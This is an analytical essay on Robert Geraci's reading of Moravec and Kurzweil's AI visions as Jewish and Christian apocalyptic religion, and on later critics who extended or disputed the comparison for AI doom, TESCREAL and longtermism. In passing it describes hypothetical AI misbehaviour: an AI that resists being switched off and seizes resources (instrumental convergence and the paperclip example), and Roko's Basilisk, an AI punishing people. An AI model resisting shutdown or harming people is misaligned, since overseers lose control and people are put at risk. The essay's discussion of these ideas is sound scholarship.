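# Robert Geraci's reading of AI as apocalyptic religion and its use in debates over AI risk

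## What Robert Geraci claimed about AI and apocalyptic religion

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion at Knox College in Illinois, studies the religious side of science and technology. In several essays and a book between 2006 and 2010, he argued that popular books about robots and artificial intelligence had adopted the plot of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He used the term "Apocalyptic AI" for the belief in those books that intelligent machines and mind uploading will bring a transcendent new world. Mind uploading is the proposed copying of a person's mind into a computer, where it would go on living.

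Apocalypticism is the belief that the present corrupt world will soon give way to a perfect one, in which the saved live in transformed bodies. It is a form of eschatology, which is teaching about the end of history and the final fate of humanity. The Singularity is a predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. A singularitarian expects it and usually welcomes it. Transhumanism is the view that technology can and should overcome human limits such as ageing, death and restricted intelligence.

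In those years Geraci wrote mostly about hopes for AI. Later writers applied his comparison, or one much like it, to fears of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. They also applied it to longtermism, the ethical view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The claim that advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity is often called "AI doom".

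### What an ancient apocalypse promised

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, define an apocalypse as a written account of a divine unveiling, and treat "the end of the world" as the popular sense of the word. Geraci compared modern robotics books with texts including 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation.

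4 Ezra and 2 Baruch are Jewish works from the decades after Roman troops destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE. In 4 Ezra, the seer asks why God lets Israel's conquerors prosper, and an angel answers that God made two worlds and that the present one is hurrying to its end. In 2 Baruch, the dead first rise looking just as they did, so that the living can recognise them, and then the righteous take on the splendour of angels and whatever form they desire. Paul told the Christians of Corinth that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, so both the risen dead and the living must receive bodies that do not decay. Revelation closes with a new Jerusalem without death, mourning or pain.

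In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) found a common plot in these books. In this plot, God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer and set up a new kingdom without evil. Because humans are tainted by sin, they will need glorified bodies to live there. All of this is part of a plan that God has already fixed.

The ancient apocalypses encouraged their first readers in times of hardship or persecution, according to *AI Apocalypse*, an Associated Press story republished by Broadband Breakfast. Geraci writes in his book that "alienation accelerates eschatology," a line quoted in Vachnadze's *artificial revelations between enchantment and enhancement*. In other words, the more believers feel trapped in an evil world, the more eagerly they expect it to end.

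### The match with Moravec and Kurzweil

Geraci's main modern texts are four books. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur, wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which brought Moravec's ideas to a far larger public. In the article *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements that the ancient and modern writers share: alienation within the world, longing for a heavenly new world, and purified bodies to live in it. By 2019, writing with Robinson, he had added a fourth, a dualistic view of the universe, and listed it first.

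Ancient apocalyptic dualism set a world under the power of evil against the kingdom to come. Geraci reads Moravec and Kurzweil as dividing mind from body, and with it machine from biology and software from hardware. On this view, value lies in the mind, and the body holds it back.

Geraci argued that these authors feel alienated because people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think before they die. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death. Geraci took this as evidence that these authors experience biological life as a kind of captivity, in which no protein-based creature can ever think as well as an immortal machine.

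In Geraci's account, a new world comes next, in which machines of transcendent intelligence spread out from Earth and turn the matter of the cosmos into one enormous thinking computer. Moravec called this the "Mind Fire" and Kurzweil called it the universe "waking up". In this world, thought replaces physical activity, and minds fully realise their potential in cyberspace.

Human beings would enter the machine by uploading their minds. Krueger (2005) reproduces Moravec's description of the operation in *Gnosis in Cyberspace*. A robot surgeon opens the skull, scans the top few millimetres of brain, writes a program that models that layer and runs it on a computer. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the body goes into spasms and dies, and the patient wakes up in the machine. According to Krueger, Moravec expected the procedure to be available by 2018. Kurzweil added that an uploaded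 mind would not always need a physical body, since a virtual one would be enough. Both men also predicted that simulation would resurrect the dead. They hold that a person is a pattern rather than a particular piece of matter, so a good enough replica would be the same person.

Geraci himself reported two exceptions to this last step in his sample. Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics researcher, expects people to add computers to their brains rather than leave their bodies behind. David Levy, who writes about AI, does not say precisely which of these will happen.

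Krueger, a scholar of religion, had raised a more basic difficulty before Geraci's 2008 article appeared. He was responding to European media theorists who called Moravec and his colleagues modern Gnostics, after the ancient movements that regarded the body as the evil prison of a divine spark. Krueger replied that Moravec and his colleagues are materialists who believe in no soul and no higher realm. They consider the body obsolete, as vinyl records became when the compact disc arrived, but not evil. They measure progress by how much information a system can process, which makes their reasoning utilitarian. They also still want bodies. Their virtual worlds are full of food, touch and sex, and people there can change their appearance as they like.

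Part of this also counts against Geraci. If Moravec thought the body was merely slow, then "dualism" is a strong word for his belief, and the parallel with a world in the grip of evil is weaker. But Krueger's other point supports Geraci. Paul's letters and 2 Baruch also express hope for better bodies rather than for an escape from having bodies, and in 2 Baruch the righteous can even choose their form, so on this point the uploaders are closer to the apocalypses than to the Gnostics.

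Geraci also found a similarity in the order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the new Jerusalem. 4 Ezra has a similar interlude, a messianic reign of four hundred years before the resurrection. Moravec's future also has two stages. First, robots do the work and people live in what he called a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden. Later, machine life replaces biological life altogether. Geraci and Robinson see an "obvious influence" of the older sequence on Moravec's. The influence is less obvious than they suggest, because anyone who expects machines to improve gradually will predict a period when they are useful before they become superior.

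With no God to drive the story forward, Moravec relies on evolution, which passes from biology to technology. Kurzweil relies on the Law of Accelerating Returns, his claim that orderly systems, including human culture, grow exponentially. He treats Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as one instance of it. Exponential growth explains why the Singularity is supposed to arrive so abruptly. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years, so a computer with a thousandth of the brain's power would be twenty years from matching the brain and forty years from surpassing it a thousand times over. Kurzweil tells critics who find this incredible that they are assuming linear growth. He still holds to the law, and a recent book of his opens by returning to it, as its reviewer Anna Sarosiek notes.

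For Geraci, this law plays the role of the divine plan in the apocalypses because it makes the good ending certain. Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher in his sample, even suggested that the laws of physics may have superintelligent machines built into them. Years later, Geraci described the substitution to the Associated Press, saying you "slide out God" and slide in your pick of "cosmic science laws".

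The substitution changes more than the name, however, because a growth curve can turn out to be measurably wrong and it involves no judgement of people. In the apocalypses, the righteous are separated from the wicked, and in Revelation the wicked are thrown into a lake of fire. None of Geraci's four elements corresponds to that judgement. In his book, as quoted by Vachnadze, he called the promises of Apocalyptic AI "almost identical" to the Jewish and Christian ones. The promises to the saved are very close, but the threats to everyone else are missing.

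### Where the likeness came from

Geraci made three separate claims. The first is that modern books about AI resemble ancient apocalyptic texts, which a reader can check by comparing them. The second is that this resemblance is inherited from Jewish and Christian culture. The third is that the resulting belief influences research funding and public policy. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two.

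Geraci wrote in 2010 that belief in transcendent computers and uploading is "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". The writers he studied almost uniformly reject the God of those traditions, but he argues that people absorb their culture's stories even after dropping its creeds, and that themes of salvation lend a popular science book authority. He suspects that Moravec's borrowing was more deliberate. In the podcast episode *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, he recalled how many biblical allusions Moravec's *Robot* contains.

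AI researchers could also have arrived at these ideas independently of religion. People nearly everywhere dislike dying, and someone who also believes that the mind is a kind of software may well think of copying it without being influenced by Paul. The expectation of runaway machine intelligence also has technical ancestors, and the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on scripture. Geraci and Robinson themselves mention the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on. To support his claim that the ideas were inherited from religion, Geraci needed to look at a society with advanced robotics and a different religious past, and he chose Japan.

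In Shinto, the indigenous religion of Japan, the spiritual power called *kami* can reside in trees, rocks and things people make. Geraci cites Minoru Asada, a co-founder of the robot football tournament RoboCup, who credits this animism with making Japanese people ready to see a machine as a friend or partner. When industrial robots first came into Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some visitors offered it prayers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. In all these cases, people treat the robot as part of a sacred world that already exists, and they don't have to leave their bodies or wait for history to end to be part of it.

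The contrast between Japan and the United States shows that advanced robotics can exist without an apocalyptic story, but it is weak evidence of what caused the Western one. The two countries differ in much besides religion, including their industries and popular fiction, and two countries are too few to separate these causes. The examples are also weaker than they seem. Geraci conceded that Mori's remark means less than the press made of it, because in Mori's Buddhism everything has the Buddha-nature, and Mori has denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever become conscious. Geraci called the work on Japan a tentative first step that needed considerably more data. He also granted that nobody could have predicted a desire to upload minds by studying ancient Christianity. He thought the line of descent was clear in retrospect, but hindsight makes such connections look clearer. It remains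 plausible that the two authors inherited their ideas from the apocalyptic stories they grew up with, but Geraci has not ruled out other explanations.

### Influence on funding and policy

Geraci (2010) claimed in *Apocalyptic AI* that the belief matters to science because it "promotes public and private funding for robotics and AI". Some of his evidence for this shows only that many people had heard of Kurzweil.

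Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts, whom he reached through robots.net and other places, and found that 30 percent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, with Moravec and Kurzweil far ahead of the other authors. The result doesn't show how many of these readers were persuaded, and the respondents were hobbyists who chose to answer. When Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him that they had never discussed these ideas. He accepted that for the most part Western robotics research "does not and cannot" depend on them.

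Geraci gave more weight to *IEEE Spectrum*, the flagship magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which then had a circulation of more than 385,000. In June 2008 it ran a special report on the Singularity. Most of the contributors agreed with Moravec and Kurzweil that the brain is a computer and that a machine could in principle equal it, but nearly all of them thought this was at least centuries away. Some rejected the idea of a Singularity. Only two essays, by the economist Robin Hanson and the novelist Vernor Vinge, argued in favour. Geraci inferred from the report that the editors thought the subject worthy of scientific debate. That is reasonable, but attention from a magazine whose contributors were mostly doubtful doesn't establish the influence he needed to show.

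Geraci had a stronger example in Washington. In 2001 the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a conference on merging nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and neuroscience to enhance human performance. Its organisers, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, wanted to make such enhancement a national priority. Both worked at the foundation, Roco as senior adviser for nanotechnology and Bainbridge as a programme director. Bainbridge later helped to found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, whose stated aims include mind uploading, so in this case a believer had influence over public money.

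Congress then debated a nanotechnology bill and invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of it. He told legislators that humans are the species that seeks to go beyond its limits and that "we're not staying with the limitations of biology". The bill became law in December 2003, and its final text included worries about cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines. In 2007 a report by the Joint Economic Committee of Congress cited Kurzweil and discussed the Singularity.

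Geraci concluded that advocacy "by Kurzweil and others" led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. The invitation and the citations are good evidence that legislators took the ideas seriously, but weaker evidence that the advocacy caused the doubling. Nanotechnology also had supporters who wanted better materials, medicines and chips, and Geraci didn't show how much Congress would have spent if nobody had mentioned transcendence. The money was also for nanotechnology, so it supports a claim about AI only indirectly. The act itself incorporated a set of concerns from the debate, so in this instance the visions may have encouraged caution as well as enthusiasm.

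Geraci's last example was Singularity University, which Kurzweil and his partners set up at NASA's Ames Research Park in California with funding from Google and several entrepreneurs. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. Geraci called the university the most dramatic proof of the movement's power. It shows that Kurzweil could raise money and attract talent, but not that the people who attended were interested in living forever. The ten subject tracks included energy, finance, law and space science, and one of the founders promised executives a view of how technology might change their companies over the next five to ten years.

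### Religion, broadly defined

Geraci calls transhumanism religious, although transhumanist groups generally describe themselves as philosophical and scientific. He relies on David Chidester, a historian of religions, who defines religion as "the negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This definition requires no god, worship or scripture. Transhumanists qualify because they think hard about what human beings are and compare humans with the superhuman beings they hope to become.

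Geraci also took the phrase "authentic fake" from Chidester and explains it as "a fraudulent set of practices that nevertheless does authentic religious work". That work is giving people a sense of transcendence, a meaning for what they do and a community to do it with. Other writers use "secular religion" for much the same thing, a movement without a god that is said to do the work of a religion, such as giving meaning, community and a story of salvation.

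This definition is so wide that learning that transhumanists are doing religion tells us very little about them. It also covers comic-book fans who argue about what separates Superman from ordinary people and philosophers who compare human minds with those of animals and angels, since both groups are negotiating the human in relation to the superhuman. Krueger had made a similar complaint about "Gnosis", which he thought some theorists were stretching until it was no longer useful for analysis. A narrower definition would not easily settle the matter, though. Beth Singler (2025), who studies digital religion, observes with her co-authors that religion and AI are both hard to define simply.

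Geraci's parallels with 4 Ezra and Revelation are specific, and their accuracy does not depend on whether a transhumanist society counts as a religious body. But the label "religion" adds associations that the parallels do not. Few readers will take the word in the sense of Chidester's formula. They will think of faith, dogma and perhaps gullibility, and the word "fraudulent" does nothing to prevent this.

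### What he set aside

In the 2010 *Zygon* article, Geraci wrote that Moravec's and Kurzweil's promises are of considerable importance "whether or not they are plausible", because they shape how the public talks about robots. He did not argue that Moravec and Kurzweil were wrong, and he added that many experts find their promises plausible. He also expected the movement to affect policy whether or not a Singularity ever occurs. He argued that if religious hopes are among the reasons for funding a technology, people should be able to see and debate those hopes, and that there are probably "better and worse religious viewpoints" to bring to robotics.

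Geraci's thesis is therefore about where a set of beliefs came from and what effects they have. Whether the beliefs are true depends on other evidence, some of which is now available. Adam Becker, in the chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), recalls that Kurzweil said in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. That did not happen, and in 2024 Kurzweil announced instead that from 2029 medical progress would give diligent people back at least a year of life expectancy for every year they lived. The missed date is a reason to distrust Kurzweil's timetable, regardless of whether he borrowed from Revelation, but it has no bearing on Geraci's account of where the hope came from.

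## How the comparison was extended to longtermism and AI doom

Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to superior machines, but by 2019, as Geraci and Robinson observed, many people were following developments in AI with human extinction in mind. They made this observation in their introduction to a group of articles in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, that came out of a 2018 conference in Bedford, England. Two of the articles extended Geraci's comparison from hopes about AI to fears about it, for very different purposes.

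### Hope and despair

In *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism*, Singler (2019) starts from Geraci's summary of the apocalyptic promise and compares two groups she had observed. One was a philosophical society that ran a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university in 2016. A speaker told the audience of about sixty that they had an ethical duty to end suffering in all sentient beings, using technology to make people happier from birth. Here Singler repeated Geraci's own comparison with new informants, matching these redesigned humans with the glorified bodies of the resurrected, and the expected merging of biotechnology, computing and related fields with God's final intervention in history.

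The other group was LessWrong, a web forum devoted to rational thinking. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an AI theorist who argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. Singler's main example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a member posted in 2010. In it, a future AI could end suffering and therefore wants people to have built it as early as possible. Such an AI might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped build it. It could also simulate the dead, so the punishment might last forever. On this reasoning, hearing the argument puts a person in danger, so members named it after a mythical creature that kills with a look.

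Yudkowsky banned discussion of the post and wrote that it had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Some people on the forum said they had heard the same story in Sunday school. Others compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because disbelief risks an infinite loss.

Singler concludes that anxiety underlies both the hope and the despair, and that both lead to calls for action. She reads the predictions as moral commentary on what people are like now, and she thinks asking only whether they come true misses this. She does not mean the comparison as an insult, and said in an interview with Brickell, in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, that religion "should not be a dirty word".

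The Basilisk resembles hell closely because it has a judge who sorts people by what they did, but it is not typical of AI doom scenarios. In the usual extinction warning, a machine with some other goal kills everyone, including the people who helped build it, because they are in its way. Singler's fieldwork shows that religious patterns circulated on a forum where people also argued about AI risk, but not that the argument for AI risk is one of those patterns.

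### Race and colonialism

Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University, wrote *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as a critique of Geraci. Ali accepts the parallel with Jewish and Christian apocalypses but faults Geraci for two omissions.

Geraci had described a longing for purified bodies without asking about race, although skin is part of the body and one of the main markers of race. Ali found only two references to race in the works by Geraci that he consulted. He also objected to Geraci's phrase "our traditionally religious concerns", because "our" presents a European experience as universal.

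Ali also complains that Geraci ignored Islam's role as the enemy against which Christian Europe defined itself. His main example is Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into three ages and expected the last to be an age of the Spirit. Joachim identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who captured Jerusalem, as an Antichrist figure. Columbus later shared Joachim's views and believed he would help free the city. Several writers trace modern technological utopias partly to Joachim, so in Ali's view the apocalyptic story already included a crusade against Islam when it was applied to AI.

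He then matches existential risk with what he calls "White Crisis", the anxiety white people feel when others contest their dominance. In his account, the "world" facing its end is the order that European conquest created after 1492, in which Europeans ranked themselves as human and other peoples as less than human. Now that those peoples claim human status, he argues, transhumanism offers a higher rank that restores the old gap. Ali concludes that Apocalyptic AI and the talk of existential risk around it form a strategy, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical", for maintaining white hegemony. He presents White Crisis as only one of the causes of transhumanism.

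Much of his evidence about the present is demographic. He describes the community as mostly white, male and Western, and cites a 2017 *Wired* feature on "Earth's Guardians" that pictured six people, all white Europeans. This is a good reason to ask whose fears receive attention, but it doesn't establish why these people are afraid. The argument also fits transhumanism better than warnings about superintelligence. A transhuman elite would be a new rank above ordinary humans, but a successful campaign to stop superintelligence would remove one of the main routes to such an elite.

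Geraci replied in the introduction to the same issue, where he and Robinson called Ali's article a "powerful remonstrance" over the limits of Geraci's analysis, which they said lacked the history and politics of race and colonialism. They added that Ali had shown how important critical race theory is to their field. Geraci thus conceded the omission, but he and Robinson did not address Ali's claim that talk of existential risk protects white dominance. Ali went further in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024), which ends by sketching an "oppositional stance" towards AI.

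### One secular religion with two endings

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres introduced the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of beliefs that they think drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match human intelligence. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were a 1990s community interested in mind uploading and life on other planets. Cosmists expect people to merge with technology and spread through space. Rationalists try to improve their own reasoning, often on the online forum LessWrong, and effective altruists use evidence to work out how to do the most good.

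The original argument was about eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the thinking behind AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. Gebru and Torres argue that the movement to build AGI still has the eugenicists' prejudices and uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. One link between the two movements is Julian Huxley, the biologist and eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957.

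According to The Immanent Frame's *beginning the intelligence age* (2026), Francis Galton, who coined the term "eugenics", wrote in 1904 that it should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". An ancestry in eugenics is different from the one Geraci proposed and much shorter.

Torres compared the bundle with Christianity more directly in an interview for Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (May 2026), which does not mention Geraci. Torres grew up evangelical, found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", and now identifies as an "ardent apostate" from the movement. Torres likened the Singularity to the Rapture, when Christ is supposed to carry the faithful up to heaven. Torres also likened visions of an AI apocalypse to the last judgement, and freezing a body for later revival to resurrection.

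Torres connects these promises with the fear of extinction through the definition of existential risk. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres points out that the term covers any event that stops humanity from fulfilling its "longterm potential". For believers in the bundle, that potential includes a superior posthuman species, a colonised universe and trillions of happy people living in computer simulations. On this reading, people who warn of doom are afraid of missing paradise. That is true of some longtermists, but the usual definition also covers extinction, and a person can object to the deaths of eight billion people without considering future simulated people at all.

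Torres argues that even the fiercest opponents in the AI debate belong to one "secular religion". Yudkowsky wants AI development shut down, while effective accelerationists want it to go as fast as possible, with no regulation. Torres calls this a "clash of eschatologies" and compares it to a family dispute, because both sides ultimately hope for a civilisation spread across many galaxies. Sigal Samuel made a similar argument in a 2023 Vox essay, quoted by Christianity Today, in which she described AGI as a project that "guarantees human salvation if it goes well" and spells doom if it goes badly.

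Critics consider the bundle too broad or too slanted to be useful. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the idea is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging, and that people have good reason to be upset by a powerful and often racist movement.

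Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer and so a member of one of the accused groups, replied in more detail in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen share assumptions that would seem strange to an outsider. Both think that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very odd. But Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, and knowing that doesn't tell you how either will vote. Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably kill everyone, whereas Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Many effective altruists accept the warnings about AI but reject transhumanism.

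Brennan responds to the religious label by noting that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. Brennan is "all for religion" if working together for a better world is enough to make one.

Torres makes a good case that these groups share a history and some hopes, but the acronym is a poor guide to what any one person believes about AI. The "clash of eschatologies" also makes the religious thesis hard to test, because people who want AI stopped and people who want it accelerated both count as evidence for it.

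Torres's own position is a further problem for the thesis. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to AGI is one in which our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". This is about as grim as anything Yudkowsky predicts, but Torres has abandoned longtermism and rejects the utopia it promises, so people can evidently give such warnings without holding the religious beliefs.

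People in the debate over AI risk have meanwhile begun using the comparison to attack their opponents. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Six months later, *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, described the TESCREAL bundle as a new religion and an "ape of Catholicism".

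### Thelot's six stages

Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, is the most explicit attempt to fit AI doom to a religious pattern. Thelot lists six stages found in most stories in which catastrophe leads to paradise, and finds all six in talk about AI. The essay cites Geraci's 2008 article when describing the paradise that Moravec and Kurzweil imagined, then turns to the "doomers" and concludes that their warnings should matter less in policy.

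| Stage | In the general pattern | In AI, according to Thelot |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | People are unhappy with a bad world | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
| Prophecy | A warning of cataclysm tells people to prepare | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | War, famine or collapse leaves only the worthy | AI takes people's jobs and upends society |
| Existential risk | Humanity's survival is at stake | A superintelligence without human values could end humanity |
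| Intervention | A god or a last-minute breakthrough saves people | A researcher makes AI share human values |
| Utopia | A perfect age begins | People enjoy abundance, settle other planets and live forever as digital minds |

The soiled state is Moravec's and Kurzweil's complaint about biology. People who warn of extinction don't need to share that complaint, and if anything they assume that humanity as it stands is worth keeping. Yudkowsky does share it. Brennan calls him one of the most "anti-death people" they have ever met, and Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, notes that his hopes for humanity include perfect health and immortality. So this stage fits the best-known doomer, but his argument would work just as well for someone who accepts dying of old age.

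In Thelot's list for the general pattern, prophecy is a warning, but in the list for AI it is a promise made by optimists. The doom warning would have been a better match, since it also tells people to act. Biblical warnings can even be conditional. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall, the people repent, and God spares the city. Calls to halt AI sound more like Jonah's warning than like the Book of Revelation, since Nineveh then carries on much as before, with no new world or glorified bodies.

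Tribulation is supposed to separate the worthy from the rest, which unemployment doesn't do. Unemployment is also missing from Thelot's summary of the doom scenario, in which people build something smarter than themselves that outwits and destroys them. An economist can predict mass unemployment without believing in superintelligence.

The stage of existential risk does come from the people who warn about AI. They rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, because both help it reach that goal. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine built to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth, including people. Thelot compares such a machine to the Antichrist because both deceive. Unlike God's victory over evil in Revelation, however, victory over the machine is not guaranteed.

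Thelot's saviour is the researcher who solves the problem of giving AI human values. Some people do see the work this way, and Ali had already mocked the "white saviors" of existential risk. Yudkowsky, however, insists that "only law can prevent extinction". Thelot's general pattern covers this too, because it counts changes in regulation as interventions, along with scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. But a pattern that includes these as well as the return of Christ is too broad to identify anything as religious.

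The comparison fails most clearly on utopia. Thelot writes that both stories await a cataclysm that is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". That is true of Revelation, but in the AI debate catastrophe and paradise are alternatives. No paradise follows if a superintelligence kills everyone, and one that shares human values could bring paradise without a catastrophe. The believers Geraci described were sure of a good ending, whereas Yudkowsky predicts disaster if people build superintelligence and wants them not to build it.

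Thelot is more persuasive in asking who would be saved. Uploading and space travel would go to those who could afford them, so wealth would decide who is saved, as faith does in Christian teaching. This supplies a version of the judgement missing from Geraci's account. But the criticism applies to the promise of salvation and not to the warning of doom, since extinction would kill rich and poor alike.

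### Extinction and apocalypse

The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan objects that human extinction and religious apocalypse are different ideas with different histories. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (*Noema*, February 2024), he grants that safety advocates and accelerationists both believe in a coming threshold beyond which everything recognisably human may dissolve, but adds that the safety advocates "emphatically want to avert" it. New Savanna's *The Christian resonance of AI Apocalypse* (2024) quotes this passage.

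Moynihan set out the longer history in his book *X-Risk*, which Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* summarises along with an interview. He distinguishes apocalypse, which "secures a sense of an ending", from extinction, which "anticipates the ending of sense". An apocalypse happens for a reason and reveals a moral order, and conscious life usually continues in a perfect afterlife. Extinction would be a pointless accident that revealed nothing, and the rest of the universe would continue without us.

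For most of Western history, he argues, people could hardly conceive of extinction, because they assumed that whatever matters could never disappear for good. Aristotle thought the arts and sciences had been perfected and lost infinitely many times. Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the other planets was inhabited. When the naturalist John Ray noticed fossils that matched no known species, he supposed the animals still lived in some unexplored region.

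Serious thought about human extinction began in the 1700s, after geology, the fossil record and the mathematics of probability had weakened these assumptions. People also began to imagine preventing it. Byron wondered whether humans might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet.

Probability matters here because it lets people worry about an event without believing it is fated. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten, whereas no one in 4 Ezra or Revelation assigns probabilities to the events foretold there.

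Moynihan has worked at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk, so he has some interest in separating the subject from religion, but his evidence about fossils and probability doesn't depend on where he works. That evidence weakens Thelot's template in particular. If the ancient apocalypses promised that the righteous would survive, then the template's stage in which humanity might end for good is a modern addition, and its presence in warnings about AI is unsurprising.

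His history is less effective against Singler, who never claimed that the idea of extinction came from scripture. People can still give a modern idea an old plot when they retell it, as some LessWrong members noticed when they recognised the Basilisk from Sunday school.

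## What Geraci has said since 2019 about AI and existential risk

By 2019 Geraci was writing about fear of AI as well as hope for it. Geraci and Robinson noted in their introduction to the *Zygon* articles that apocalyptic ideas about AI were getting a lot of media attention. They cited news reports of Stephen Hawking warning that AI might replace humans and Elon Musk warning that it might become an immortal dictator. They wrote that humanity's fate "will be up for grabs" if machines come to think a thousand times faster than people.

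The contributors had met at a conference on the lawn of the Panacea Society, a Christian community founded in 1919 whose members believed that the Garden of Eden had been in Bedford. Its last member died in 2012, still waiting for Jesus to return. Geraci and Robinson called the AI apocalypse "a very different one" from anything the society's founder would have imagined, since some people expect it to end humanity violently and others expect it to make humans like gods.

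Geraci had noticed that many people now feared AI, but the definition of Apocalyptic AI did not change to reflect this. Its four elements still lead to a glorious machine world, and none of them is extinction. Geraci left it to Singler and Ali to say what the fear meant for his comparison of AI to apocalyptic religion.

### What India changed

Geraci's book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) follows Apocalyptic AI from the United States to India. According to Blackwell's synopsis, the ideas gained some acceptance there, but Indian scientists and futurists revised them, and traditional Hindu values could add to how the rest of the world thinks about AI. Geraci concludes that other visions should temper the apocalyptic one.

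This is a recommendation, whereas his earlier work mostly described and explained. He gave his reasons in AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, shortly before the book came out. Living in India had made him more interested in collective solutions to global problems. He conceded that promises of cosmic transformation might do some social good, but said that Silicon Valley "shouldn't be the hegemonic source" of the values behind AI.

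Geraci may still be right that the ideas descend from Christianity if Indian futurists took them from American books. But most of these futurists did not grow up in a mainly Christian culture, so a Christian background is probably not what attracts them to the ideas.

In the same interview Geraci admitted that a scholar of religion may be inclined to see religion everywhere, as a worker with a hammer sees nails, though he didn't think he was "too far off the mark". Scientists in India would tell him that religion and science had little to do with each other there, and then describe the religious rituals in their laboratories. Almost anyone would call those rituals religious, but forecasts about machine intelligence are a less clear case, so the risk of seeing religion everywhere is a more serious worry there.

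### His later remarks on religion

In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) still traces the hope for immortal robot bodies to Christian apocalypticism, which he considers especially strong among American Protestants. He adds a more general explanation from the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge (Bainbridge also helped organise the 2001 conference on human enhancement). In their theory, people trade with one another for what they lack. Everyone wants perfect health and most people want not to die, but no human can supply either, so people invented gods as trading partners who could. Geraci reasons that people who stop trusting the gods will look for another supplier, and that science and technology looked like one in the twentieth century.

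Geraci concedes that the theory "may be wildly inaccurate" as an account of how religion began, yet says it "perfectly explains" why some people now look to scientists for immortality. That gives the theory too much credit. If the wish for immortality is universal, the Christian inheritance is less needed to explain it, though it might still explain why the story includes a sudden break in history and new bodies. Neither explanation covers the fear of extinction, which people do not seek as they seek immortality.

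The 2024 article also qualifies the contrast with Japan that Geraci drew in his early work. He now writes that Japan became a "robot nation" through great effort by policymakers, scientists and industry, and that an ageing population and the post-war economy gave them the opportunity. He still thinks Japan's religious history made it possible to connect Shinto and Buddhism with robots.

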